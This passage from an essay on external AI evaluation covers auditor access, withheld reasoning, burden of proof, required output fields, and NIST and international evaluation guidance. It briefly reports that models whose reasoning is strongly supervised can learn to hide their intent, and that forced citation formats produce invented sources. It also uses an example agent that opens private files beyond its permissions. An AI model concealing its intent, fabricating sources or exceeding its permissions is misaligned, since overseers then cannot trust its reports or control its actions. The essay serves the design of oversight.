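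The matching is their own interpretation of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. Under their scheme, measuring calibration from token probabilities requires AL2. They also count time as part of access. A full trace is of limited use to an evaluator without time to read it, and Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They range from AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to AAL-4, where auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.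 Auditors would get access in proportion to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance.

The output evaluators need depends on the claim they want to support. To show that "the agent opened no private files in 300 logged runs", they need a list of the files it opened. To show that "the agent never hides what it does", they need much more. Access alone establishes neither claim. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have already committed to giving outside evaluators access, which leaves the problem of making the results useful.

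### What does the evidence cost, and why do providers withhold it?

A harness can collect some of this evidence by logging the tool calls that pass through it, which requires nothing extra from the model. Getting the model to fill in extra fields is riskier, because it can lower accuracy or change behavior. The model already writes reasoning text, and Anthropic sends customers an encrypted copy, so the drawback is in letting people read it.

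Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent illicit distillation, in which others train their own models on Claude's output without permission. It adds that a model trained this way could gain capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic originally showed the raw reasoning when it introduced extended thinking, partly because observing how Claude thinks makes its answers easier to understand and check. That benefit remains, but Anthropic now seems to give more weight to preventing copying.

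According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI hid the reasoning of an early reasoning model both to protect its lead over competitors and because it feared that publishing the reasoning would create pressure to clean it up during training. OpenAI's own research gives this fear some support, because it found that models whose reasoning is strongly supervised can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

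Providers don't seem to have given public reasons for withholding token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders could analyze them to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. This can't fully explain OpenAI's practice, since GPT-6 Sol withholds token probabilities only when reasoning is on, and anyone trying to learn the model's architecture could turn reasoning off.

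The usual reply to the copying objection is that developers can show sensitive material to evaluators without showing it to everyone. NTIA, a US government agency, noted that a controlled software interface can reduce the risk to trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe temporary accounts, nondisclosure agreements and rules that limit each evaluator to the information the job requires. Brundage and colleagues add that part of an audit team could visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material, or that an AI system could analyze it and pass on only the findings. Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements have to protect both sides.

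This reply works better for a government institute than for a hospital, which can't negotiate a secure reading room with every provider. Charnock and colleagues write that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

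The encrypted copies would allow a less demanding arrangement. The hospital could store the encrypted reasoning from 1,000 test runs, and a trusted auditor could choose 20 at random for the provider to decrypt. The provider would reveal the reasoning from 2% of the runs, only to the auditor, and wouldn't know in advance which runs would be chosen. With suitable cryptography, it also couldn't alter the text afterward. Providers would have to build this service, but models wouldn't have to produce anything new.

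The copying objection is also much weaker for other kinds of evidence. A citation or a list of opened files reveals far less about how to build a model than the model's reasoning does, and customers whose own software runs the tools already have the list. The concern about training pressure, however, still applies after evaluators get the reasoning text. They should be able to read it, but benchmarks shouldn't award points for innocent-looking reasoning, because that would give developers an incentive to train for it.

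### Who should have to prove what?

Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. Whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof, so the choice of presumption can matter a great deal.

A developer might claim that the booking agent reads the private file in fewer than 1% of bookings. If the default assumption is that the rate is 1% or higher, the developer has to show that it is lower. At the usual 5% threshold, 299 logged runs without a violation would be enough, because that result would occur just under 5% of the time if the rate were exactly 1%. If the default assumption is instead that the rate is at most 1%, a critic has to show that it is higher. Two logged violations in 20 runs would be enough, because the chance of two or more at a 1% rate is about 1.7%.

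Suppose the interface returns only "Done". The evaluator's data then look the same whatever the agent does, so a valid test with a 5% threshold will overturn a presumption of innocence or guilt at most 5% of the time, and only by chance. The agent will nearly always pass if it is presumed innocent and fail if it is presumed guilty. Under a presumption of innocence, developers therefore benefit from an interface that shows nothing about what the agent did. Requiring developers to prove their claims removes that advantage.

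A developer can avoid this burden by making no claim about the property, so a buyer or regulator that cares about the property has to ask for one. The hospital would do this by refusing to buy an assistant without a measured citation record. The developer also shouldn't choose which evidence to submit. If it runs ten tests and hands over only the best result, the evidence is weak. It should hand over complete records or let somebody else run the test.

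### Objections to required fields

Users see only text, so text is enough to evaluate claims about what they experience, such as whether an answer sounds more certain than it should. But a patient whose record the assistant opened has been affected whether or not the pharmacist sees a log, so evaluators sometimes need to see more than users do. Cen and Alur's example of the US car industry is similar. Manufacturers disclose fuel economy figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits them, although drivers never see the measurements. Because users see only text, there is still a reason not to make the model write differently for the test, so the recording should happen in the background where possible.

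Another concern is that requiring richer output would shut out simple systems. A program that translates menus has no sources to cite, so it would fail a rule that demanded citations and tool logs from every system. If the required output depends on the claim being made, the program's developer can still support a claim of accurate translation with the program's text and a reference translation. A harder case is a small company that builds a product on a large provider's model. The company may want to show how the product searched the web but have no way to get the provider's search log. A fair rule would let the company make a narrower claim and would require the log from the provider.

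The most serious objection to required fields is that they invite invented content. In Kabra and colleagues' study of Bloomberg's assistant, requiring a citation after every sentence led to more answers with addresses that retrieval had not returned. A required format can also lead a model to skip the work that the fields are supposed to describe. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs when thinking is off and they request JSON output.

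Evaluators can reduce the problem by permitting "no source found" in the prompt, penalizing a false citation more than a missing one, and using software to reject passages that don't match a retrieved document. A confidence value is harder to protect, because any number from 0 to 100 is valid and no single value can be shown to be false.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance has so far concentrated on what evaluators should record and publish. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft of voluntary guidance called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities. In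 a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University urged the agency to also treat reliability as an objective of its own.

NIST had planned further guidelines for other types of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest draft on November 24. The draft covers uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks, and is open for comment until February 22.

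The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, provides a more detailed list of records to keep. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* states that average scores are not enough. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, and separate logs for any model that acts as a judge. Evaluators should also record the model version, the exact version of the test code, the settings, and the company hosting the model, since the same model can have different capabilities on different hosts.

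The document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although the group notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. It therefore gives the least guidance on honesty and permitted conduct, where a plain reply is least informative.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by the same group, recommends that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous data, techniques for attacking models, and enough test questions to keep developers from training on them. They can give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the system's developer. Expectations should be proportionate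 to the system's risks, and the post warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Neither document requires developers to make their systems return confidence values, citations or traces, so an evaluator could follow both even if every logged reply was just "Done".

### Three ways to design a requirement

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
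|---|---|---|---|
| One mandatory envelope | Every system returns an answer, a confidence value, citations and a trace | Every system has the same fields, so gaps are easy to count | Some fields won't apply, and asking for them can change the answer or invite invention |
| Requirements that depend on the claim | The evaluator collects the evidence that each reported property needs | The evidence fits the claim | Somebody has to maintain the list, and developers can avoid it by claiming nothing |
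| Recording by the harness alone | The harness saves everything that passes through it, and the model gets its normal prompt | The test doesn't change what the model is asked to do | It misses tools that run on the provider's servers and any confidence the system doesn't volunteer |

Identical fields in the single envelope may not contain comparable evidence. One system's 0.9 may be a stated confidence and another's a token probability. A trace may come from the harness or from the model's own account. The envelope would need to label the origin of every value, which would remove much of the simplicity that makes it attractive to leaderboard maintainers.

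Evaluations should rely on harness records by default, because these take little extra work to collect and don't depend on the model's honesty. The records are enough for many claims about tool use. Evaluators can also use them to measure agreement among repeated answers, but not the calibration of a model's stated confidence unless the model was asked to state it.

The output an evaluation requires can depend on the claim being tested. By default, the evaluator starts with the harness's records and asks the model for an additional output field only when the claim concerns something the model itself has to produce. The evaluator should then also run some items with the normal prompt to check whether the request changed the system's behavior.

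### Fields for three claims

Every claim needs the basic records from the international guidance, such as the model version and settings. The table shows what an evaluator could add for claims about calibration, groundedness and permitted conduct.

| Claim | Field | Who produces it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A confidence value for each answer, labeled as stated confidence, token probability or agreement | The model, the provider's software or the harness, respectively | Compare many values with the share of answers that are right |
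| Calibration | The full prompt, including the context in which any token probability was read | The harness | Repeat a sample of the runs |
| Calibration | A right-or-wrong verdict and the rule behind it | The evaluator | Have people mark a sample independently |
| Groundedness | Each factual claim, with the document and exact passage that support it, or "none" | The model | Match the passage to a saved copy of the document, then judge whether it supports the claim |
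| Groundedness | The searches and the documents that reached the model | The software that runs the search | Compare the citations with the log |
| Permitted conduct | The permissions, written down before the test | The organization that deploys the system | Compare them with the instructions the system received |
| Permitted conduct | Tool calls and results, in order | The harness | Compare them with the operating system's record |
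| Permitted conduct | Files opened and computers contacted, including by helper scripts | A recorder outside the agent | Run an agent built to break the rule and see whether the recorder catches it |

These fields support only limited claims. If the developer claims that a source determined the answer, the evaluator also needs runs in which that source has been edited. To claim that a violation was deliberate, an evaluator should add the reasoning text, where available, as supporting evidence.

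The number of runs matters as much as the fields. Suppose the assistant is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The evaluator needs about 250 answers at that level to estimate the accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. Five confidence levels would require more than a thousand answers in all, which is manageable for short questions about doses but expensive for tasks that take an agent several hours.

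Claims should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the provider replaces the model behind the drug-dose assistant, the old calibration figures describe a system the hospital no longer uses.

If a required field is missing, the evaluator can still publish the results, but without the claim that depended on the field. A report on the booking agent might read: "The agent completed 96% of bookings. We did not record which files it opened."
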